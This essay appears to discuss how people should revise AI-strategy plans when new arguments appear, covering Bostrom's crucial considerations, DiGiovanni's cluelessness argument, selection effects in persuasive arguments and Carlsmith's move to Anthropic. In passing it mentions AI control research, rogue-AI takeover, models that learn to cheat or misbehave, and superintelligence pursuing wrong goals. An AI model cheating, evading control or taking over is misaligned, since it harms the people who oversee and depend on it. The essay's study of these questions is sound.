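The same limit applies to swings that build up in small steps, such as a gradual move from 1.25 to −1.25 and back. The estimate also settles in the long run. If it settles at a value other than zero, its sign eventually stops changing. If it settles at zero, its sign may keep flipping, but by then it hardly matters what he does.

Before the estimate settles, its sign may be little better than a guess. Suppose the estimate is 1, the remaining standard deviation is 5, and the possible true values follow a normal distribution. Zero is then only a fifth of a standard deviation below the estimate, so the adviser has about a 42% chance of being wrong about whether the plan is good, even if he has made no mistake.

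### Giving the newest argument too much weight

Near the end of his 2014 talk, Bostrom advised people to assume that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they first appear. People discover new crucial considerations every so often, so someone who finds an argument with radical implications should allow for further discoveries when deciding how much to revise his plans, even if he naturally wants to revise them radically.

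The martingale property helps explain this advice. Suppose someone's estimate falls from 10 to −10 after one argument and returns to 10 after the next. If he expects six more changes of that size, his remaining variance must be at least 6 × 20² = 2,400, a standard deviation of about 49. On a normal distribution with that spread, an estimate of 10 has only about a 58% chance of having the right sign. It would be inconsistent for him to expect the swings to continue and also be confident in his latest answer.

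Instead, he could treat each argument as a rough measurement of the plan's value. Suppose his initial estimate is 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and each argument is an independent measurement whose error has a standard deviation of 10. If the first argument points to a value of 10, his estimate should rise only to 2. If the second points to −10, his estimate returns to 0. A third argument pointing to 10 raises it to 1.4, and if the arguments keep alternating, the fifth raises it from 0 to 1.1. Someone who fully adopts each argument's conclusion swings between 10 and −10 on the same evidence.

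Averaging is the wrong response when a new argument refutes an old one. A hiker who learns that their compass needle was painted at the wrong end should turn around, not average the old and new directions. Bostrom's advice applies best when the new argument outweighs the old one without refuting it.

Bostrom also recommended more analysis and warned against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible. The plan with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 shows why. Acting now is worth 1 on average. If the adviser could wait without losing anything until he knew the true value, and then go ahead only if it was positive, the plan would be worth about 2.5 on average. Waiting usually has some drawback, but acting irreversibly now gives up all of the additional 1.5 or so.

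Bostrom also suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. A person who is partly selfish and partly altruistic could give more weight to their selfish aims, which are nearer and easier to judge, until their altruistic reasoning becomes stable. He also favoured building civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such questions, although he admitted that a further crucial consideration could count against even that.

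### Where the theorem stops helping

The limit on large changes applies to someone who has listed every possibility, given each a probability, and worked out everything that follows from what he knows, which nobody has done. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) gives the example of a person who knows that people who stop eating beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on bad farms for each calorie they provide. He has never put the two facts together. When someone points out that a campaign against beef might therefore increase suffering, he changes his mind without learning any new fact about the world.

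The limit also depends on the variance, which nobody can measure for a plan about superintelligence. If the standard deviation is 50 instead of 5, the adviser could expect up to 400 changes of 2.5 or more. If the possible values are so extreme that the variance is infinite, this argument sets no limit.

Even a few more reversals may take too long to arrive. If four remain and one arrives each decade, the estimate will settle in forty years, too late for a government that must decide this year whether to pause AI training.

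In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. We are clueless when we have no adequate grounds to judge whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. Helping someone across a road, for example, delays a few drivers, which may change when a couple conceives a child and so who is born. That child might become a tyrant, but so might the child the couple would otherwise have had, and we have no reason to think either more likely. In cases of simple cluelessness like this one, the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so we can decide by the effects we can foresee.

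In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions, but no good way to weigh them. A pause in AI training gives researchers more time, but it may also let computing power accumulate or help less careful developers catch up. These reasons are about different things, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

### Values without a single number

In 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extended this worry to everything an impartial altruist might do. Such an altruist gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni bases his argument on unawareness, which means that people haven't thought of some of the possibilities that matter and have imagined others only in outline. "A misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a vast number of different futures, some much worse than others.

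He thinks that expected values under these conditions should be intervals. Suppose a project has an expected value of −20 to 30. On his view, choosing a single figure in that range would be arbitrary because the evidence doesn't support one. The project is better than a guaranteed loss of 20 and worse than a guaranteed gain of 30, but it is incomparable with any guaranteed outcome in between, including doing nothing.

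Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If two options are equal, adding one unit to either makes it the better choice. Adding one unit to the project only moves its interval to −19 to 31, which leaves it incomparable with doing nothing. So a slight reason in favour of a plan, such as an intuition that might be a little better than chance, can't settle the choice.

Two options can sometimes be compared even when their expected values are intervals. Under DiGiovanni's rule, which philosophers call maximality, one option is better than another if its expected value is higher under every reasonable set of probabilities. Suppose there are two such sets. Plan A is worth 5 under one and −5 under the other, while plan B is worth 4 and −6. Their intervals overlap, but A is better because it is worth one more than B under both sets.

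DiGiovanni's main worked example is research on AI control, which is meant to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad aims. In one of his calculations, the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that a rogue AI ends up controlling the future. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future run by benevolent people, 0.1 to one run by malevolent people and 0.9 to all other outcomes. He values the rogue AI's future at 0.7, the malevolent one at −0.2 and all other outcomes at 0. The research is then worth 0.0058 if the benevolent future is worth 2, but −0.0122 if that future is worth only 0.2.

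The sign changes when the benevolent future is worth about 1.4, or twice as much as the rogue AI's future. Someone confident that well-meaning people would do far better than a rogue AI can reject the second calculation. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can justify that confidence, since nobody knows what either would do with the universe, though he calls his own figures wild guesses. Another pair of calculations varies the effect of the research itself. The research is slightly good if it reduces the chance of an AI takeover by half a percentage point, and harmful if it increases the chance by the same amount, perhaps by making companies complacent.

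The general argument has three premises:

- The normative premise is that an impartial reason to prefer one action must be a reason to expect that a better-informed version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb.
- The conceptual premise is that if we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no grounds to expect either action to come out ahead, or to expect a tie.
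- The empirical premise is that we do understand the consequences of our actions that coarsely.

DiGiovanni concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He applies this even to Bostrom's advice to do more research, because the research might lead someone to a worse plan than they would otherwise have followed. His conclusion still allows other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion for the people around us.

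One could resist this by assuming that effects nobody has thought of cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. In *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, DiGiovanni (2026) replies that each discovery should change what we expect of the effects still unknown. For example, an AI welfare campaigner might realise that a misaligned AI could exploit people's sympathy to gain power. Having missed one danger, he may have missed others, or he may have just found the worst one. It is unclear whether he should now expect the remaining effects to be better or worse than he did before, or by how much.

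A question in *AMA* (Tremlett, 2026), an EA Forum session where DiGiovanni answered readers, describes a case where symmetry holds. An urn contains biased coins, and for every coin that lands grey 70% of the time, another lands grey 30% of the time. Someone who draws a coin should give grey a probability of exactly 50%. DiGiovanni accepted this, but denied that the unknown effects of our actions come in matched pairs. A person who prefers exact probabilities can agree that they don't and still make a best guess. The dispute is over whether that guess is more than an arbitrary choice.

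### What past reversals predict

One argument for the empirical premise, which DiGiovanni calls the pessimistic induction, is that people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed the apparent value of their plans, so they will probably discover more. He cites an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill about someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. That person would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force.

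In the *AMA*, a critic addressed as Ben asked for one clear example of people who had been confident that an action was good until something they hadn't considered made them confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni had cited early warnings about AI, which may have encouraged people to found AI companies. Ben doubted that the people who gave the warnings had ever been so confident.

DiGiovanni suggested the problem of replacing beef with smaller animals, since many campaigners had probably thought that eating less beef was clearly good. But he also thought Ben had set the wrong test. If people move from a very uncertain "probably good" to a very uncertain "probably bad", that is some evidence that their first verdict depended on what they had left out.

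Ben replied that he had known of both problems for years. He remembered reading about the smaller animals in a 2007 post, and in 2011 Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea. Ben thought people had misjudged risks they already knew about. He added that effective altruists used to talk a lot about undiscovered crucial considerations but had mostly stopped, and that their current discussions seemed like more precise versions of those from 2016.

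The disputes over AI strategy partly support Ben. Critics objected to openness within days of OpenAI's launch, and METR warned about a developer pausing alone before Anthropic promised to do so. In both cases, policy later changed mostly because a consideration already in print was given more weight. Yudkowsky's first plan better supports DiGiovanni, because for about six years it left out the possibility that a superintelligence could know what is right and pursue something else.

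DiGiovanni answered that people can know of a danger in general terms and still underestimate it because they haven't pictured the specific ways it could come about. He counts this as a kind of unawareness. That is plausible in some cases, but defining unawareness this broadly makes the induction hard to test, since almost any misjudged risk could then be evidence for it.

Ten years without a new crucial consideration is also limited evidence. If new ones arrived at random about once every five years, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be about 14%. If they arrived once every fifty years, it would be 82%. Ben's experience is therefore evidence against frequent discoveries but weak evidence about rare ones, and one rare discovery could be enough to reverse a plan. Another reader thought the movement was too young to provide good examples and suggested looking back a thousand years.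 For example, the alchemists who found gunpowder while seeking eternal life could hardly have imagined modern war.

### Replies to the premises

In August 2026 the EA Forum ran a competition for the best critique of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). The judges awarded three main prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another had worked with him, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

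In part of his first-prize essay, Elliott Thornley accepts the use of many sets of probabilities but denies that we then have no impartial preferences. Suppose there are two reasonable views about AI. Working for a careful company is worth 10 on the first view and −10 on the second, while campaigning for a pause is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second. A third project is worth −1 on both. Neither of the first two options is better than the third on both views. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 0 on both views, which is better than the third project's −1.

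If this is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because we have an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to the third project. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called it a neat argument but doubted that people could identify such options in practice. The argument also doesn't help us choose between the company and the campaign, the choice that people working on AI dispute. Clifton gave little weight to an option being best on one view if it is terrible on another.

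Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, challenged the rule behind the conceptual premise. Under that rule, maximality, two options are incomparable even if one comes out better under a thousand sets of probabilities and worse under only one. Vinding proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his measures takes the interval of possible values for each option and divides the distance between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. If one plan is worth −4 to 16 and another −5 to 5, the midpoints are 6 and 0 and the half-widths are 10 and 5, so the first plan is preferable to a degree of 6/15, or 0.4.

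This makes good use of information that maximality ignores, but the result depends on where the intervals end. If the first plan's lower limit is −16 instead of −4, its midpoint falls to 0 and the preference disappears. Clifton thought the limits were too vague for the method to guide anyone.

Other critics reject intervals altogether. A reader of DiGiovanni's summary cited the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued that probabilities should be exact. Elga described two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and the other costs $10 if it happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone who gives the event a probability of 10% to 90% can't compare either bet with refusing it, and might refuse both. DiGiovanni generally answers such cases by saying that people who can't compare two options may choose the one that avoids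 the loss. This allows them to take the profit, but doesn't settle whether turning it down would be irrational.

West thinks people are often unaware of a consideration because they have not worked out what follows from facts they already know. He models their estimates as a martingale, which means that further reflection is not expected to raise or lower them on average. If the current estimate is *v* and the change still to come has variance *R*, the probability that reflection will reverse the estimate's sign is at most 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*), whatever the shape of the distribution. This limit is 96% for an estimate of 1 and a variance of 25, which is almost useless, but it falls to 10% when the estimate is three times the standard deviation of the remaining change.

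West proposed estimating *R* from how much one's view has changed so far. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In West's example, it switches moves at its 16th round of search, switches back at the 18th, and stops at the 20th because its choice has been stable. The method works for plans if people tend to find the largest considerations first, as West believes they do.

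A commenter objected that chess programs have learned from huge numbers of games and can fail badly in positions unlike those they were trained on. West agreed that estimates of *R* deserve some scepticism. He also acknowledged that reflection may settle on a wrong answer because facts are missing, and that the best examples of reversals he knows involve missing facts. Cardiologists could have thought about extra heartbeats for years without discovering that the drugs would kill people. West's method therefore weakens the argument where people already have the facts, but it does not make the medieval altruist any less clueless.

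Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, questioned how far the empirical premise extends. His story starts with a button certain to make humanity vanish, and most people who value humanity's survival would say we have reason not to press it. The choices then become less clear, moving from stopping a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone to persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. At each step, success becomes less certain and side effects matter more. For example, a failed attack might teach humanity to defend itself better.

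Buhler showed that there must be a line between choices we understand well enough and choices we don't, and asked why every choice people actually face should be among those we don't. He didn't claim to have found a realistic choice that escapes the argument. A commenter pointed out that the choice in the button example seems clear only because its description includes the long-term outcome. DiGiovanni accepts that people with much more evidence and better theories could compare some actions. In the *AMA*, he guessed that people are already getting slightly better at this, because rapid progress in AI makes it easier to reason about what will shape the distant future.

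The pseudonymous essay that tied with Vinding's argued against the normative premise. It proposed asking whether an action is better or worse for each individual, setting aside everyone for whom we can't tell, and judging the action by its effects on the rest. DiGiovanni found this more plausible than he had before, but doubted that it would guide many decisions. A donation for malaria nets would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we would still have to weigh them against each other. A pause in AI training raises the same difficulty.

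Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, examined a more practical response that doesn't depend on refuting any premise. It holds that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni had already answered that we would lose something by neglecting the reasons that remain, such as honesty and compassion.

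Someone who gives DiGiovanni's argument a 90% chance of being right could still be tempted to act on the 10% chance that it's wrong, since the whole future might be at stake. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can compare those stakes with reasons of a different kind, but he says he isn't very confident in this reply.

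## When to distrust an argument that reverses a plan

DiGiovanni's critics tried to refute his argument premise by premise. A reader who can't find a false premise may still have good reason to doubt a conclusion, because clever people can argue convincingly for things that aren't true. A convincing argument should therefore change our minds less if somebody searched hard to find it.

### How searching weakens the evidence

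Suppose an attempt to argue for a true conclusion produces a convincing argument 90% of the time, and an attempt to argue for a false one does so 5% of the time. A convincing argument from a single attempt is then 18 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Someone who thought a plan had a 20% chance of being harmful, and then heard such an argument that it is, should raise their estimate to about 82%.

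If the author made twenty attempts and published only the best, the argument is much weaker evidence. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a convincing argument for a false conclusion, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a true conclusion still yields a convincing argument 90% of the time, such an argument is only about 1.4 times as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false. A reader who gave the conclusion a 20% chance of being true should then raise that to 26%. Even if twenty attempts were certain to succeed for a true conclusion, the ratio would be only 1.6.

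An argument that reverses a plan may have been picked from many attempts because it was the most convincing, and a reader can't tell this by studying the argument itself. This can happen without any dishonesty. If twenty people each write one sincere essay, readers will pass on the one that impressed them most. The search for crucial considerations selects arguments in the same way, so it will turn up some convincing mistakes along with any real discoveries.

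Failed attempts to argue for a conclusion are evidence too, if the reader hears about them. Suppose each attempt has an independent 90% chance of convincing the reader if the conclusion is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. The probability of two failures followed by a success is then 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.9%, if the conclusion is true, and 0.95² × 0.05, or 4.5%, if it is false. The full record is therefore evidence against the conclusion, by a ratio of 5 to 1, even though the last argument was convincing.

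Long arguments are also less likely to be right, because every step must hold. If an argument depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bostrom's case against the secretary's mailing list depends on about five such steps.

This calculation is easy to misuse. The 33% is the chance that the whole argument holds, but the conclusion could be true for some other reason. If it has a 10% chance of being true when the argument fails, its total probability is 39%. Steps that depend on the same assumption also tend to be right or wrong together, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. A hostile critic can also split almost any argument into ten steps, assign each one a 90% probability, and conclude that the argument has only a 35% chance of being right.

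An argument with a one-in-three chance of being right can still be enough to reverse a plan. If the plan does 10 units of good when the argument is wrong and 30 units of harm when it is right, the plan's expected value is about −3. An author who can't make an argument more probable can therefore make it more pressing by raising the stakes, which are highest in arguments about human extinction.

### Arguments that fit any conclusion

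In *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to judge styles of argument. A style has high resistance if people can't easily use it to defend whatever they had already decided on for other reasons. He compared this to falsifiability in science, writing that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". His examples come from people working on AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency.

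A careless company, an army or a criminal can use the argument "It will be built anyway" as easily as a careful company can. Unless the person making the argument also estimates how likely others are to build the technology and how much more dangerous they would be, rivals could give the same reason.

Buterin recommended two defences. One is to hold fixed principles that forbid some actions however good the case for them seems. The other is to avoid incentives that would distort one's reasoning. In the earlier calculation, avoiding such incentives reduces the number of attempts a person makes in one direction, and a principle makes that number irrelevant for the actions it covers.

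Opponents of reform have long favoured the argument that a deliberate attempt to improve society "only serves to exacerbate the condition one wishes to remedy" (Albert Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, 1991, as quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*). Hirschman, an economist who also examined this argument in a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, called it the perversity thesis. He also described a futility thesis, that reform will make no difference, and a jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. The three theses correspond to a negative benefit *b*, a benefit of about zero, and a large side effect *h*.

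Hirschman later wrote in The American Prospect that such claims had recurred since the French Revolution. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, he showed that they were mechanical, exaggerated and often wrong. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) reports that people on the left also use them, though Hirschman thought the right was fonder of them.

Historical examples can show that people make an argument habitually, but not how often it is right. The crime-prevention reviews allow a rough check. Someone who predicted that every programme would increase crime would have been clearly right about 22 of the 645 effects and clearly wrong about more than a third. If people make the same prediction about every reform, we learn nothing about the latest one from hearing it again, because they would have made it anyway.

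Many arguments about AI have the form of the perversity thesis. People argue that pauses build up an overhang, that unilateral pauses help less careful developers, and that warnings teach models to misbehave. An argument of this form is useful if it has a specific mechanism and some estimate of its size. The overhang argument has both, so people can calculate how much of a pause the overhang would cancel, whatever they think of Altman's reasons for using the argument.

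### Readers who can't judge and authors who don't want to

A reader may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones in a particular field. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who reinterpreted ancient history as the result of cosmic disasters. Velikovsky's argument seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

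Alexander stopped trusting such arguments after he read other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, the story of Noah's flood couldn't be a record of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of the arguments that had convinced him therefore had to be wrong, so he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professional archaeologists believed. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, which makes the ratio 1 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

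He applied this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. His model was the doctor who ignores exciting new studies until repeated trials have confirmed them. AI strategy has no such trials and no settled body of experts, so readers who distrust their own judgment still have to decide whom to rely on.

Gregory Lewis looked instead at the motives of the person making the argument in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). He imagined Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

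Lewis gave two reasons to be surprised when the best option for the arts is also the best for welfare. First, options that are extremely good for one purpose often sacrifice another, just as elite runners and elite throwers train differently. Second, even without such a trade-off, many other options are very good for the arts, and one of them will probably happen to do better on everything else that matters for welfare. If there are twenty options and the two purposes are unrelated, the same option is best for both only 5% of the time. The chance is higher if the purposes are related, and higher still if there are few options or one is far ahead of the rest.

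A claim that something is best for one purpose and fairly good for another is much less suspicious than a claim that it is best for both. Lewis worried about people who accept an important new consideration and then find that it supports what they were already doing. His example was charity workers who become convinced that the far future matters most, and conclude that fighting present-day poverty is the best way to improve it. They point out that direct attempts to influence the far future are speculative, but don't ask whether the long-term effects of fighting poverty are any less speculative. Lewis called this motivated stopping, and admitted he had made the same kind of argument himself.

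He advised discounting a biased person's argument without ignoring it. A Christian apologist will select the evidence that favours belief in God, so her listener should be less persuaded than that evidence alone would justify. But she may still be right, and she may know things the listener doesn't.

### Should worried people help to build AI?

Perhaps the most consequential reversal in AI strategy is the argument that people who fear advanced AI should help build it at a frontier developer. Following this advice means working for a company whose products they fear, so the argument warrants both careful consideration and suspicion.

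In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to help design Claude's character at Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe and that no company had an adequate plan for preventing one. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justified the risk of building it with present knowledge, and he saw only one viable justification, that somebody else might build it anyway.

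Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic began with what a frontier company is unusually well placed to do. It can study the most capable models, publish what it learns about making them safe, show that models can behave dangerously, set an example for the industry, and support regulation with the authority of a company that would have to comply. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was more likely than most to do these things, and that they probably outweighed the harm of its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, though he noted that a fair comparison must include what its staff would be doing instead.

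Carlsmith also denied that his decision depended on this judgment. By default, someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so working for a harmful company is harmful. But individual employees can be exceptions. He knew people doing safety work at companies he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

He replied to those who would rather campaign for a halt that a halt is mostly a way to buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research. People inside a company can also promote restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

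Buterin advises people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that speeds up progress on frontier, fully autonomous AI. This rule is about the employer, so it applies to Carlsmith even though he works on Claude's character rather than its capabilities. The argument for joining is the kind such a rule should block, because employees can defend it almost whatever the company does. They can take pride in their influence if the company behaves well, and say it needs conscientious people even more if it behaves badly.

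The selection calculation shows when a rule would do better than judgment. Suppose joining would do 10 units of good for 40% of the worried people who consider it, and 10 units of harm for the other 60%. Each person makes one honest attempt to justify joining, and joins if convinced. If that attempt convinces 90% of those who would do good and 5% of those who would do harm, the average result is 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 units per person. If they want the job badly enough to try twenty times, 64% of those who would do harm also convince themselves, and the average falls to 3.6 − 3.84, or about −0.2. A rule against joining would produce zero, which is slightly better. But for people who can judge honestly, the rule loses 3.3 units per person, and the companies will fill the vacancies with people who worry less.

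Much therefore depends on how strong the temptation is. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company, since he would lose money if his work suggested that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering, partly because he could give money away and partly because he also valued security, freedom and being able to help his family.

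Another Anthropic employee commented that the shares hardly affected his thinking, and that his social circle and high-status job probably biased him more. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because the donor still has a reason to want the company to prosper. An employee in the thread explained that the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Suppose such an employee pledges shares worth $1 million and the company adds $3 million. If the share price then halves, charity loses $2 million.

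Carlsmith did several things that make his argument easier to trust. He published his main views about AI before he joined the company, so readers can see whether they change. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and said that losing the ability to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. He claimed only that the job might be his best option, and he mentioned serious doubts about it. One was that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their designers' specification, in which case writing a better specification won't help much.

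Carlsmith was vaguer about what Anthropic would have to do to change his mind. He thought the company might one day have to drop out of the race, but didn't say when. A reader who asked for the conditions quoted an interview in which Karnofsky had also declined to name a threshold. Carlsmith wrote that he was wary of any case for joining that relied on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices. That was prudent, because within four months the company had withdrawn most of its promise to pause alone. His argument is reasonable for someone with a specific safety job, a public record and a real willingness to leave. It gives much less support to the general claim that people worried about AI should help build it, since most of those who rely on that claim have none of the three.

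### The case against distrust

Distrust of clever arguments usually protects whatever people are already doing. An existing plan also depends on a series of arguments that somebody selected, but people have stopped noticing them. If a critic multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a five-step argument for reversing the plan, but never does the same for the plan itself, people will keep the plan because nobody has examined the arguments behind it.

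People also question unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones. A director might hear ten bad arguments for her programme and ten equally bad ones against it. She studies the critics' arguments closely and finds the flaw in seven, but skims her supporters' arguments and finds the flaw in only two. That leaves eight arguments in favour and three against, and she may sincerely believe that she has weighed the evidence. She could then dismiss the remaining three opposing arguments by calling them "galaxy-brained". The label has low resistance in Buterin's sense, because anyone can attach it to any complicated argument they dislike.

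Deferring to respectable opinion has its own dangers. A law student who had researched eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that its supporters, including eminent judges, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who trusted the experts would have accepted these arguments, a mistake they would have avoided by resisting clever arguments in general.

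Some strange reversals have also been right. Giving a model permission to cheat sounds like an absurd way to prevent wider misbehaviour, but it worked in several experiments. A sceptic who dismissed every prediction of backfiring as Hirschman's perversity thesis would have sent more teenagers on prison visits that were meant to deter crime but made them more likely to offend. The argument that persuaded Yudkowsky to stop trying to speed up superintelligence was stranger still, but even people who reject his institute's current campaign for a halt mostly agree that a superintelligence wouldn't automatically be good.

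Alexander accepted this objection. He thought people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. Lewis warned that people too eager to discount others for bias will entrench their own beliefs, partly because they take disagreement as a sign of bias.

### Reversing the direction of the change

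One partial remedy is to test the existing plan as well as the proposed change. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) wanted to correct for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. In a well-known demonstration, described in slides on the US National Academies website, researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group chocolate bars, then let everyone swap. About 90% kept what they had. If the two groups had similar tastes and chose what they liked, about half of the students overall should have swapped.

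The reversal test applies to a quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, we ask whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Only a few of the possible levels can be the best one nearby. If a dial has 100 settings and two are better than their neighbours, a setting chosen without regard to merit has a 2% chance of being one of those two. The LessWrong entry *Reversal test* gives the example of people who oppose longer lifespans, who should either want shorter ones or have a strong reason to think the current length is ideal.

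The test applies naturally to the speed of AI progress. Chip prices, investors and competition between companies set the current speed, and none of these is designed to produce the safest one. Someone who argues that slowing down would backfire should therefore say whether speeding up would help. If they think it wouldn't, they have to explain why the current speed happens to be the right one. If progress later doubles in speed and they then prefer the new speed, they are probably attached to the status quo rather than to any particular pace.

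He may have a good answer, such as that changing speed in either direction could be disruptive, or that the first attempt at a pause could use up political support that people will need later. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that many defences of the status quo can meet the challenge. The test also fits some plans badly, because they don't lie on a single scale. A pause by one company and a pause by all of them both slow AI down, but one may increase the risk and the other reduce it. Passing the test also doesn't show that someone is right. Yudkowsky would have passed it in 1999 by answering that faster would be better.

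### Checks worth keeping

When a conclusion suits the person who reached it, it is useful to ask how many arguments people tried on each side. Funding people who disagree, as Open Philanthropy did, makes a one-sided search less likely. But an argument found after many attempts may still be true, and no one can count the attempts that others dropped.

Alexander's method of comparing rival cranks also works for AI strategy. A reader can collect the best essays for and against a pause, for openness and for secrecy. If each convinces him until he reads the next, he should give little weight to feeling convinced. The comparison won't show him which essay is right, though, and he may miss an error they all share.

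It also helps to imagine an opponent making the same argument. If a company's reasons for going ahead would sound just as good coming from its most reckless competitor, the company also needs to give evidence that it differs from that competitor. This test works better on slogans than on mistakes in detailed arguments. For example, Yudkowsky's original case for building a superintelligence was specific and carefully reasoned, and a rival couldn't have used it to defend building a different technology.

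Anyone who wants to overturn a plan should first measure the steps in their argument that can be measured. Experiments have shown, for example, that adding stories about bad AI to a model's training text has less effect than one might fear. But the measurable steps may not determine whether the plan is good, as happened with the heart drugs.

Before adopting a surprising plan, a person can write down what would make them abandon it and give the list to someone who has nothing to gain from the plan. This makes it harder to keep finding new excuses to continue. But the list will omit anything its writer failed to imagine, and an organisation under pressure can rewrite its conditions, as Anthropic did.

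Fixed principles are most valuable against arguments for doing things that people have learned to regret, such as deceiving the public or seizing power for the public's own good. People who follow them can avoid some terrible mistakes without having to find the flaw in the argument. The principles will also occasionally rule out the right action, and they don't help anyone choose between a pause and careful development when both are honest and legal.

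A reversal that people can't easily undo needs stronger evidence. A weak argument can justify postponing a grant for a month, but not releasing a model's weights. This rule favours waiting, so it fails when the effects of waiting are also hard to undo, as when a company loses its lead during a pause.
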